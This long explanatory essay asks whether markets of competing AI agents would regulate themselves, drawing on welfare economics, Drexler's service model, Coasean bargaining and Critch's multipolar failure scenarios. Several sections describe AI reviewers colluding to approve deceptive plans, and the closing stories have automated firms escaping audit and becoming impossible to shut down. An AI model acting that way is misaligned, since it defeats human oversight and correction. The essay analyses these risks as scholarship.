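# Will Many Competing AI Agents Regulate Themselves as Markets Do?

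## What it would mean for AI agents to inherit market order

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, with little supervision of each step. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think that such agents may spread across the economy in the coming decade, making plans that involve their own transactions and business relationships. If a great many agents working for rival principals trade and bargain with one another, they will produce an overall pattern of prices, output and conduct that nobody designed. Writers disagree about whether that pattern would serve people or gradually reduce their control over decisions, even if no single system were at fault.

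The hopeful view rests on an inference from economics. Self-interested people trading in markets often produce useful order without a plan. AI agents will trade too, either for goals of their own or for principals who want to gain, so we should expect useful order from them as well. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) come close to saying this explicitly in *Beyond the Sum*. They describe how thousands of firms with no common authority mine, refine and assemble what goes into a space rocket. They then define a market participant as anything that can take in information, decide, and respond to supply and demand, which AI agents can do more or less by construction. They list several ways agents differ from people (reactions in milliseconds, exact copying, perfect sharing of what each copy learns) and count every one as an advantage. Both work at a company, Fewsats, and their paper argues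 for building payment and identity systems for agents, so it seems appropriate to discount their optimism somewhat. Others draw the same inference, though. *Economy of Minds* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that interact economically, invokes Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek, the two economists usually cited for the argument. It also discusses an early program based on the idea, Baum's "Hayek Machine", in which simple agents held property, accumulated wealth and competed.

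The word "emergence" doesn't imply a good outcome. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He finds it as central to epidemics and economic instability as to anything else. The optimists expect benign emergence, an unplanned overall pattern that serves the people affected although no participant aims at it.

### Smith's merchant and Hayek's tin

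Smith used the invisible hand in an argument against import restrictions in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). His merchant prefers to keep his capital near home, where he can watch it and knows the law, and he seeks profit by investing it where the product will be worth most. Since a society's revenue is the sum of the value of such products, each merchant raises it while thinking only of his own gain. Smith hedged this claim, writing that the merchant "frequently" serves society better than if he had meant to, and that his not meaning to is not "always" the worse for society. The same chapter describes merchants and manufacturers who had obtained monopolies of the home market, and who, Smith thought, could combine more easily than scattered farmers. In his account, competition makes the pursuit of private gain serve the public, but it also gives competitors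 a reason to escape it.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, instead asked how an economy can use knowledge that no one person has. His examples include knowing about a half-empty ship, an idle machine or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly and is lost when summarised in statistics for a planning board. Prices let people act on it without collecting it centrally, which Hayek illustrated with tin. Whether a new use for tin appears or a mine closes, the few people who know about it bid for tin or sell less of it, and the price rises. Users elsewhere economise, makers of substitutes find more customers, and the price of the substitutes rises in turn. The adjustment spreads, in Hayek's words, "without an order being issued", to people who never learn what caused it.

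The commentary *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* describes the price as both a message about scarcity and a motive to act on that message. Bowles, Kirman and Sethi (2017), in *Retrospectives*, call the result by its usual name, spontaneous order, meaning the coherence that arises when prices coordinate the independent actions of many individuals with limited local knowledge.

Hayek wrote that market adjustments are probably never perfect in the economist's sense, and that it is a marvel people move in the right direction at all. He argued that the flow of goods continues because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. He rejected the idea that economies are steady because random disturbances cancel out, arguing that an economy has too few elements for that. On his account, having many AI agents would not be enough to make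 a market stable. The agents would also have to know different things and respond to what has changed.

Bowles and his co-authors admire Hayek's account of prices, but in a VoxEU column they dispute his belief that it logically implies free-market policy. In a Santa Fe Institute article, Bowles mentions that the way markets process information can produce bubbles and crashes.

### What the first welfare theorem proves

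Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and others formalized the invisible hand in the 1950s. An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every market clears while each buyer and seller takes prices as given. By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium leads to a Pareto efficient allocation if consumers are locally non-satiated, meaning that arbitrarily close to any bundle of goods there is another they would prefer.

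The proof is short. Take an economy in which people start with goods and trade them, and suppose some other allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices that person's new bundle must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least their income, since otherwise they could have afforded something nearby that they liked better still. Write *p* for the prices, *ω* for what each person starts with and *y* for the proposed new bundles. Adding up over everyone gives

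Σ *p·y* > Σ *p·ω*.

But the new allocation can include only goods that exist, so its total value cannot exceed the value of what people started with. The supposed improvement is therefore impossible. Including firms makes the proof longer but doesn't change the argument.

The lecture notes *GE Analysis* (2025) spell out the conditions built into the theorem's definitions: every relevant good must trade in a market at publicly known prices, and households and firms must act as price-takers. Factory smoke usually has no market. It is an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction that produces it, and the theorem does not cover an economy that leaves such costs unpriced. It also does not cover a seller large enough to move the price. Because the theorem concerns the choices buyers actually make, an agent that misjudges its principal's wishes could help bring about an outcome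 that is efficient only according to the agent's mistaken view of those wishes.

Even where all the assumptions hold, the conclusion guarantees neither fair shares nor survival. *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) drops the standard theory's assumption that everyone can live without trading, and models farmers who differ only in how much land they own. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of food requires one unit of land and one of labour. Each person needs one unit of food to live and can supply two units of labour. There are one and a half units of land per head, but half the farmers own none. The land can feed everybody with food to spare. But if all the landless lived and offered their work, labour would be in surplus and its wage would fall to zero, so they could not eat. In the equilibrium that Coles and Hammond find, the wage is just enough to live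 on and only some of the landless have work. With these numbers, a quarter of the population starves while the landowners eat two and a half units each on average. The outcome is Pareto efficient, because saving the rest of the landless would leave the landowners with less. Redistributing land would save everyone, as would a flat payment to each person funded by an income tax, but food subsidies would save nobody.

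The theorem also does not guarantee stability. It describes an equilibrium but does not show that trading leads to one. In *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, Scarf let each price change in proportion to the excess demand for its good, which is roughly how textbooks describe market adjustment. He constructed economies in which prices cycle and never settle unless they start at the equilibrium. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), Anderson and colleagues ran Scarf's economy in the laboratory as a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers and trade when the offers meet. Average prices orbited in the direction the model predicts.

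Goeree and Lindsay (2016) replicated this in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, and found that the swings reduced efficiency and made the division of the gains less equal. When participants instead submitted whole schedules of the quantities they would trade, rather than single offers, prices in the same economy converged quickly. This seems to be the most useful result in the group for thinking about AI agents, because only the rules of trade changed, while the goods, the preferences and the participants' self-interest stayed the same. Kirman (2016) argues more generally in *Complexity and Economic Policy* that economists have assumed, but never proved within their standard model, that participants left to themselves will organise into a satisfactory state.

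The optimist can fairly reply that real markets among people work tolerably well, whatever the proofs leave out. Human traders in an ordinary double auction are well known for reaching the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examines whether large language models, the text-trained systems behind most current agents, do the same, and starts from the premise that there is no a priori reason why they should. If they do not, their markets may need different rules from human ones.

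### Efficient, stable, under human control

"Benign" therefore needs to be split into efficiency, stability and human control. A system is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. It is stable if it settles down and recovers from shocks. It is under human control if people, individually or through their governments, can see where it is heading and change its course when they dislike it.

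A system can have any one of these without the others. A market may allocate goods very well on ordinary days and still crash every few years. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language-model traders in asset markets, raises a similar concern when it suggests that such traders could make it hard to know whether a speculative bubble will arise. A cartel can hold prices steady for decades while wasting a good deal. A rationing office may answer fully to elected ministers and still send coal to the wrong towns, for the reasons Hayek gave.

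Of these senses, economic theory helps least with control. The welfare theorem has no term for it, and Hayek counted its absence as an achievement because he wanted to "dispense with the need of conscious control" over the whole economy. But people in his market still controlled their own parts of it. The "man on the spot" decided what to do with his ship or his tin, and a legislature could change the law under which he traded. If agents take over the decisions on the spot as well, hardly any people will direct even their own parts of the market. That arrangement might still be efficient, and it might be stable, but it is not quite the one Hayek was praising.

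### When sensible choices add up badly

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how unplanned order goes wrong. In one version, two fleets, A and B, fish the same sea, and each can restrain its catch or fish hard. The first number in each cell of the table is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fishes hard** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

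If B holds back, A earns 5 by fishing hard and 3 by holding back. If B fishes hard, A earns 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. So A does better by fishing hard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both fish hard and earn 1 each, when each could have earned 3 if both had held back. Whatever the exact numbers, a game has this form if exploiting a restrained rival has the highest payoff, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual exploitation, then being the only one to hold back.

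The result is stable because neither fleet gains by changing its strategy alone, but it is inefficient for the fleets. This does not contradict the welfare theorem, whose assumptions fail here because each fleet's catch reduces the other's and no price reflects the damage. The same table would apply if "restrain" meant keeping a person to review an agent's trades and "fish hard" meant removing the reviewer, provided the payoffs fell in the same order. Whether they do is an empirical question.

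Two qualifications limit what the model shows. First, players can sometimes escape the dilemma by meeting repeatedly or by signing a contract that a court will enforce. Software may have another way out. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Tennenholtz in which programs that can condition on each other's source code reach cooperation as an equilibrium even in a single round. Second, a bad result for the players can be good for everyone else. Competitive markets and overfishing have the same incentive structure but differ in who is harmed. Two shops that undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers benefit from the lower prices. If the shops' pricing agents learned to cooperate, the shops would gain and the customers would pay more.

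### Choosing a comparison class

Large populations of independent AI agents are new, so judgments about them depend heavily on a prior, meaning what people expect before they see evidence. People usually take their prior from a comparison class of cases they think are similar. Optimists compare AI agents to commodity markets, such as Hayek's example of tin, and to open-source software, where programmers across many employers and countries write and repair code that anyone may use. Pessimists compare them to bank runs, overfishing and arms races. In a bank run, each depositor withdraws because others may, and a sound bank can fail as a result. States in an arms race arm because their rivals do, and end up poorer and no safer.

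The starting point matters more when the evidence is weak. Suppose one person gives benign order a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, and both then see a result that is twice as likely if benign order holds than if it doesn't. The first should move to about 89% and the second to about 33%, so they would still disagree even though both had interpreted the result correctly. Most of the present evidence is probably weaker than that. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes the existing economic simulations as heavily restricted, often to markets of two agents with fixed rules of interaction, and much smaller than a society.

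Neither class of cases clearly fits AI agents. Commodity markets rely on courts, property law and inspectors, so traders do not create all of their order themselves. Open-source code, unlike fish, does not run out as people use it. Hadfield and Koh resist simply relabelling the people in existing economic models as AI agents, partly because small differences in individual behaviour can grow large when everyone is responding to everyone else. The same caution applies to the pessimist's analogies. Instead of counting analogies, it is better to ask which features separate the good cases from the bad and whether AI agents would have them. The dispute depends on five such conditions: whether people can correct mistakes as fast as agents make them, whether the agents' judgments are independent, whether rules and bargains bind them, who owns the machines and so controls the spending, and which kinds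 of agents become more common under competition.

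## Why rival services and cheap bargaining might produce order

The optimistic case for AI agents rests on two independent arguments. The structural argument is that if rival suppliers provide many narrow AI systems, each system would have little chance to seize control and could help check the others. The bargaining argument is that agents could make bargaining so cheap that people would settle conflicts they now leave to governments or leave unresolved.

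### Narrow tasks and rival critics

Eric Drexler worked out the structural argument in most detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general intelligence belongs to a whole economy of services rather than to any single system. It was his alternative to the common picture of advanced AI, in which one system improves itself until it far surpasses people and then pursues its own goals. Drexler's services are comprehensive because they include developing new ones. If nobody offers a system for some task, development systems build one, guided by what customers ask for and by models of what people approve of.

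The argument for safety begins with how limited each task is. A translation system may need broad knowledge of history, sport and chemistry, but its task ends once it has translated a piece of text. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that capable agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Drexler points out that this applies to goals about the future, whereas a system that finishes its work in a second gains nothing by surviving until next week. Developers who train such a system for speed and efficiency will also tend to remove any effort it spends on survival or gathering resources.

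AI services are also developed separately from their use. For example, one system trains a translation program, and the customer receives a finished product that does not rewrite itself. Engineers can therefore test a component, hold it fixed and limit the information it receives. Customers pay for services and could get all of them this way, so Drexler sees no compelling practical reason to combine everything in one self-modifying agent.

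Rival providers then supply the checks. Engineers already compare competing designs, send them to independent reviewers and hire "red teams" to attack them. Very capable reviewers might collude, approving a deceptive proposal because they would also gain from it. Drexler responds to this worry by listing the conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
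|---|---|---|
| **Number of parties** | few | many |
| **Defectors** | partial collusion enough | one defector enough to spoil it |
| **Similarity** | shared histories and objectives | different histories, opposed objectives |
| **Decisions** | repeated, visible to all | single, mostly hidden |
| **Knowledge of these facts** | common to all parties | patchy |

Suppose ten critics review a deceptive plan and any one of them can expose it. If each would go along with it 90% of the time, and their choices are independent, all ten go along only about 35% of the time. If they are copies that always choose alike, all ten go along 90% of the time.

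This argument is good for the systems it was designed for, which answer questions inside an arrangement somebody has built. The builder can erase memories between questions, withhold information and reward critics for finding faults. Nobody has that power over an open market. Agents that trade with the same counterparties every day at published prices make repeated decisions that others can see, which makes collusion easier, and a cartel may not need every seller to join. Large numbers and rival interests carry over from Drexler's design to markets more easily than its other protections.

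Drexler did not claim that an economy of services would regulate itself. He observed that the global economy already acquires resources, protects itself and improves its technology without anyone directing it. He called these tendencies "tropisms", the word for a plant's turning towards light, and denied that they amount to a will. But he thought harmful agent-like behaviour might arise from interactions among service providers, and he wanted more research on how to avoid it. He also warned of enormous risks if autonomous corporations used a broad understanding of the world to maximise profit without constraint. His model seems best read as a recommendation about how to build AI and a claim that ordinary engineering already tends in that direction. Whether competition would preserve that tendency is a separate question.

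### The danger of a single centre

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised AI, makes a more political version of the argument in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. It compares a multipolar world, in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates, with a world in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. In the second world, a single accident, theft or act of extortion at that organisation could compromise everything. The organisation might also impose one set of values permanently, and the contest to lead it would favour ruthless people. It would probably put less effort into attacking its own systems than many outsiders would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily. Rival states might also strike before it consolidated its position.

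The institute admits that a multipolar world has serious dangers too, including wider access to biological and cyber weapons, repeated attempts at takeover, and traps like the prisoner's dilemma. The list supports the institute's modest conclusion that such a world may be the lesser evil and deserves more study than it gets.

How much dispersal helps depends on how many parties it takes to cause the harm. The argument looks strong against tyranny, because nobody can permanently impose one set of values on the world while a hundred strong rivals resist. But if each of a hundred independent parties has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing a dangerous pathogen, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.5% per year. Each added party increases this risk because it could cause the disaster alone, whereas adding critics helped in Drexler's case because any one of them could stop the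 deception.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also offers a model from computer security, the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system. A program running on seL4 can reach a region of memory only with explicit permission, so an attacker who breaks into one component gains only that component's powers. Mathematical proofs establish this isolation, and autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood attack in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The institute rightly treats this as a success for decentralisation, but the components can be fallible because they all run on one core that they cannot alter. That core remains a single point of failure, so its developers kept it small and proved it correct. An economy of AI agents would presumably need something comparable.

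### Whether AI capability stays spread out

Both versions of the structural argument fail if one supplier pulls far ahead. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is unlikely because innovation is rarely "lumpy", a long-held view he repeats in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler's report. Progress usually comes as many modest improvements made in different places. A project that finds one gains a modest lead, and its rivals catch up or find something else. A small project could get ahead of the rest of the world only with an advance worth more than nearly everything its rivals discover in the meantime.

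Hanson compares the fear of a single dominant AI to the prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalism would end with a few giant firms. He writes that most scholars today do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. If large AI firms are dangerous, he would start by removing what now favours large technology firms, including patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

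The critics Hanson quotes doubt that AI will divide so neatly into separate services. Rohin Shah thought deep learning had shown that a system trained as a whole outperforms one assembled from parts. He expected AI services to come first and a single general agent to beat them at most tasks once someone could build it. Peter McCluskey considered a project to cure cancer in which people check that each sub-task is compatible with human welfare. He thought the checks might delay the cure by hours or by months, and it unsettled him that this came close to being a reason to use one unified agent. Hanson replied that the best machine-learning systems already have a lot of internal structure and that systems with a wider scope will need more.

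Later events have favoured the critics on one point. Developers now train a few general models at great expense and adapt them to many uses, which can change market structure greatly even if the total cost stays the same. Suppose an economy has 1,000 tasks to automate, and each needs its own system costing $1 million. The total is $1 billion, automation advances one task at a time, and anyone with $1 million can enter. Now suppose that a general model costs $900 million and each adaptation costs $100,000. The total is still $1 billion, but no task is automated until somebody has spent $900 million, after which every task can be automated for $100,000. Few firms can afford to build the general model, and innovation is lumpy in the way Hanson thought rare.

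In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) distinguish companies that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from companies that customise other companies' models, such as Harvey and Sierra. The economists expect the market for agents to become about as concentrated as the market for models if suppliers of agents need their own models. Services built on the same model may also share its errors, which would weaken the independence that Drexler's critics need.

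Drexler returned to his model in 2023 and thought its abstract outline still fitted well. He had expected specialised systems for specialised services, not a general technology like language models, which could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He argued that general models make specialisation easier, because developers can adapt them to a role with further training or written instructions, and can still leave out lasting memory and communication between models. But he accepted that general models weakened his claim that a general agent would be needlessly complex, and he thought such agents would probably be developed despite the value of narrower services.

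The structural argument still holds in part, because developers can give a thousand services separate roles and narrow permissions. But suppliers that rent the same model are less independent than they look, and an agent told to run a business profitably for a year does not have a bounded task in Drexler's sense. The argument now depends more on what developers and customers choose to build and less on how the technology naturally divides.

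### Coase and the truck

Hanson's question about what a firm should make and what it should buy goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using a market is costly. Transaction costs are what it costs to find a partner, agree terms and enforce the agreement. Shahidi and colleagues observe that much of this expense is human labour spent on learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance, and that AI agents could do all of it at very low marginal cost. They expect the boundary between making and buying to move a good deal if that happens.

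Coase later applied the same reasoning to externalities, which the first welfare theorem doesn't cover when they have no price. Suppose a polluter and a neighbour can bargain without cost, and the law clearly defines their rights. If an outcome is wasteful, both could gain from a deal to change it, so they have a reason to keep bargaining until no waste remains. This holds whether the law gives the polluter a right to pollute or the neighbour a right to clean air, although the choice determines who pays whom.

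For example, suppose a delivery truck can legally drive down a street of ten households or take a detour that costs its owner 20. The fumes cost each household 3, or 30 in all, so the detour would save 10 overall. The households could pay the owner 25 to take it, leaving the owner 5 better off and the households 5 better off in total. But if bargaining costs each household 2, the total is 20, twice the gain, so they make no deal. If agents reduce the cost to 0.01 per household, the total is 0.10 and the deal leaves a net gain of 9.90. The deal becomes worthwhile once bargaining costs less than 1 per household.

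A government could instead give the households a right to clean air. The truck's owner would have to pay 30 to pass, so he would take the detour, and nobody would need to bargain. But suppose a second truck's detour would cost 45. Driving through and compensating the households would produce an overall gain of 15. If bargaining costs 20, the owner takes the detour and that gain is lost. Whichever side holds the right, one of the two trucks takes the wrong route unless bargaining is cheap enough to make a deal worthwhile.

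Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds a political programme on this possibility. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that has learned their preferences in detail, for instance that they tolerate loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday. In his own truck example, the agent of a household with an asthmatic child sets a high price for entering the street, and the truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the other agents drop their prices and clear the road. A city council could not write a rule that accounted for all this because, as Hayek argued, nobody can collect such knowledge in one place.

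Easier bargaining might also help people who are too scattered to organise. Krier describes 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price for a factory's extra emissions. He proposes that communities settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes rather than through the market.

The potential gains extend beyond pollution. Shahidi and colleagues note that phone companies profit when customers choose contracts that don't suit their usage, which competent agents would make less profitable. Agents could also make better market designs practical. In David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's deferred acceptance procedure, applicants propose to their favourite employers, each employer provisionally keeps the proposals it likes best and rejects the others, and rejected applicants try their next choice until the rejections stop.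 No applicant and employer then prefer each other to the matches they have, and applicants gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. The procedure needs long rankings that people find tedious to produce, but an agent could derive them from a paragraph of description and its principal's behaviour.

The bargaining argument is stronger than vaguer appeals to spontaneous order because it identifies a cost that prevents good outcomes and explains how agents would reduce it. It requires each agent to serve its principal, but not to care about society. Its supporters disagree somewhat about how loyal agents will be. Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents quickly because switching will cost almost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents that a platform supplies for use there. Bowling-shoe agents may work better on the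 platform because they have access to its data, but they may steer customers towards what suits the platform and make it harder to leave.

### What private valuations prevent

In the truck example everybody knew what the detour and the fumes cost. People usually do not know each other's valuations, and they have reasons to misstate their own. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this can prevent full efficiency even when communication is free. Consider one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation. The two valuations are independent and come from continuous, overlapping ranges, so that neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile. No bargaining procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

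- trade takes place whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does;
- each side does best by following the procedure, given what it privately knows;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider contributes money.

The difficulty is that a buyer will understate his valuation if doing so might lower his price. To remove this temptation while keeping every worthwhile trade, the procedure can charge him the seller's valuation, which he cannot influence. For the same reason, it must pay the seller the buyer's valuation. Each then receives the entire gain from the trade, but the trade produces that gain only once, so someone else has to cover the shortfall. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can meet both aims without a shortfall.

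To see the size of the problem, let the ten households act as one buyer of clean air. Suppose their total harm *v* and the truck owner's detour cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40. Both sides privately name a figure, and if the households offer at least what the owner asks, they trade at the midpoint. The best-known equilibrium of this procedure has simple formulas:

households' offer = ⅔*v* + 3⅓

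truck owner's demand = ⅔*c* + 10

A deal therefore requires *v* − *c* to be at least 10. With harm of 30 and a detour cost of 20, both figures are 23⅓, and the deal just succeeds. With harm of 29, the households offer 22⅔, and the deal fails even though it would have produced a gain of 9. On average the parties obtain about 84% of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can do better in this case.

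The theorem rules out capturing every possible gain, but capturing 84% is far better than getting nothing, as people do when bargaining is too expensive to begin. The deals that fail are also the ones with the least to gain. In ordinary markets, the losses shrink quickly as more buyers and sellers join, because each trader has less influence on the price.

For shared harms, though, larger numbers can make agreement harder. If the truck takes the detour, every household on the street gets cleaner air whether or not it contributed. With thousands of households, what one household says the detour is worth hardly affects whether the deal succeeds, but it does affect what that household pays, so each has a strong reason to understate the value. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone must take part voluntarily, the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile shared project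 can fall towards zero as the group grows. Fumes, noise and ugly buildings are shared harms of this kind. Agents probably have a better chance of improving the market for phone contracts than of replacing the rules on air pollution.

The theorem would still apply if agents could read each other's source code, which *Multipolar AI is Underrated* presents as an aid to cooperation. The code shows how an agent will use the valuation its principal gave it, but the principal may have given it a false one. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold some information to get better prices.

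### Holdouts, clubs and self-assessed taxes

A related problem arises when every member of a group can block a deal. If the truck's detour costs 45 and each household has a right to clean air, the owner might offer each household 3.50, slightly more than the harm of 3. Once nine have accepted, he has promised 31.50 and would still gain by paying the tenth anything less than 13.50, so every household would like to be the last to accept. Faster communication does not remove this incentive to wait, and agents can wait more patiently than people because their time costs less.

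Krier anticipates this with the example of a developer who needs the consent of a whole neighbourhood. His first remedy is a voluntary bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that a homeowner who overstates her minimum could make the deal fail and would not be paid more, because everyone receives the same price.

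Whether that works depends on how the club sets the price. Suppose nine owners would accept 10 each and one would accept 30, while the project is worth 200 to the developer. The true minimums add up to 120, so the project should go ahead. But a common price that satisfies everybody must be at least 30, so the developer would have to pay at least 300 and leaves. If the club instead pays each owner the amount she entered, the bill could be 120, but then an owner can receive more by exaggerating. The club might still help by preventing staged negotiations in which everyone tries to be last, but the theorem still applies, because it covers any voluntary procedure without outside money.

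For chronic exaggerators Krier adds a self-assessed tax, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. An owner who claims that her property is worth $10 million in order to block a development must pay tax on $10 million. In the usual version she must also sell to anyone who offers the price she declared, which discourages her from declaring too little. Let *v* be her true valuation, *p* the price she declares, *t* the annual tax rate and *Q(p)* the chance that someone buys at that price during the year. Her expected gain is

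(*p* − *v*)·*Q(p)* − *t·p*.

If she raises her declared price *p* slightly above her true value *v*, her expected receipts rise at the rate *Q(v)*, which is her chance of selling, and her tax rises at the rate *t*. Honesty is therefore best only if the two rates are equal. If her chance of selling is 5% a year, the tax must also be 5%, and an honest owner of a $10 million property pays $500,000 a year. She has a reason to overstate if the tax rate is lower than that, and to understate if it is higher, at the risk of losing a home she would rather keep.

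Krier would also make any coalition that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose by the veto, such as tenants who face higher rents. Both measures could reduce obstruction, but neither is voluntary like the club, because somebody must have the authority to collect the tax and decide what the veto cost. They gain efficiency by giving up the theorem's condition that nobody loses by taking part. That may be a sensible trade, since governments make it all the time, but it brings back part of the coercion the scheme was supposed to replace.

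### When messages cost nothing

The effort of sending a message can be useful when it discourages bad ones. Suppose 100 people seek jobs at ten firms. If an application takes an evening, each person applies to three firms, and each firm receives 30 applications on average. If agents write the applications without any effort from the applicants, everyone applies to all ten firms, and each firm receives 100. The number of jobs is the same, but the firms have over three times as much to read, and an application no longer shows that the sender particularly wants the job. Each applicant still does better by applying to all ten, so the situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion and cite evidence that employers already face it. A commenter on Krier's essay made much the same objection but thought AI interviewers might help employers cope.

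The street would have the same problem. If claiming asthma takes no money or effort, many households may claim it, and one person might invent several households. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect markets to need better proof of identity, along with fees for actions that agents would otherwise repeat without limit. They mention charges for social media posts and a service from Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, that lets website owners charge automated visitors. A fee is better than the effort it replaces, because somebody receives the money, whereas an evening spent on an application is lost. But somebody must set the fee to roughly match the harm each message does, and a fee that is small for a rich sender may be large for a poor one.

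Sellers can also adapt when buyers get better at shopping. Many economists predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences for the same goods, because anyone could compare prices. Shahidi and colleagues report that this largely didn't happen. Firms made prices harder to compare, and better matching between people and products made it easier for sellers to charge different prices. They think agents could repeat the pattern, but treat the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question. That caution seems right, given how confidently people made the earlier prediction.

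### What Krier leaves to the state

Bargaining cannot begin until someone decides who holds which rights. Krier calls this a constitutional choice, and would start from existing law and let democratic politics revise it. He accepts that the choice affects more than who pays whom. A poor farmer who needs cash may accept a low price for the right to pollute his land, and people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. To limit inequality, he suggests that governments supply basic agents or computing credits. These would help a poor household negotiate as skilfully as a rich one, but it would still have less money to bid with. Trucks might then pass mainly through poor streets, even though every household had accepted the deals.

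He also says the state must enforce contracts. If a truck's agent agrees to the clean air fee and the company refuses to pay, a court must be able to compel payment, although he expects automated escrow and reputation systems to handle many small cases. How to hold agents to their agreements is a large, separate question.

Some acts must stay outside the market. Someone who intends to release a pathogen, Krier writes, "is not a market participant to be bargained with". The state must therefore forbid catastrophic acts as well as enforce agreements about ordinary ones. Keeping one authority strong enough to restrain all other parties also answers part of the objection that, in a multipolar world, each additional party with dangerous capabilities adds to the risk.

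That authority also needs restraint. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers cannot make binding promises about how they will use their power in the future, because no higher authority can enforce those promises. Krier hopes that public records of agents' deals would make expropriation more embarrassing and that automated audits would expose corruption. These measures could help a good deal where courts and voters can act on what the audits find, but rulers who can ignore courts and voters could also shut down the audits.

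## Why competition might remove human control

The street in Krier's essay works only while a court can make the trucking company pay and a council can see what the trucks are doing. Competition might take away both abilities, even though nobody wanted to lose them. That would be a multipolar failure, a harmful outcome that arises from the interaction of many agents and that no single agent caused or intended. The best-known account of the idea is *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021). It tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, and no single company, government or machine is to blame in any of them.

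### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with competing technology companies that sell "management assistant" software, which reads a client's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions start to fall behind their competitors, which pushes them to automate too.

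The most automated companies answer offers faster and can handle more deals at once, so those in materials, property, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them. Together they form what Critch calls the production web, which can run without input from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their employees with software and robots, and the employees have left with generous retirement packages.

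Oversight then falls behind. Human-run banks are too slow for the web's transactions, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. The companies also sell people many goods at very low prices, which makes harm hard to prove in court because antitrust policy is mostly based on whether consumers are worse off.

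By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, people depend on the companies' facilities for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer have to keep anyone content. They gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

The story is persuasive because almost every step before the end looks like a good decision to whoever takes it. A company buys software that raises its profits, a supplier prefers the customer who answers first, and a shopper takes the lower price. The ending is harder to explain. The companies sell to people at the start and ignore them at the finish, and Critch attributes this to objectives that nobody wrote down. He describes each company's aim loosely as maximising production, but the real aims are large, opaque networks of parameters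 that developers tuned for productive business practices. (People could also lose influence by losing their incomes, which is a separate mechanism.)

### Why the variants end alike

In one of Critch's variants of the story, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, the banks keep the companies' business by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and these countries' economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for the companies to be shut down, governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

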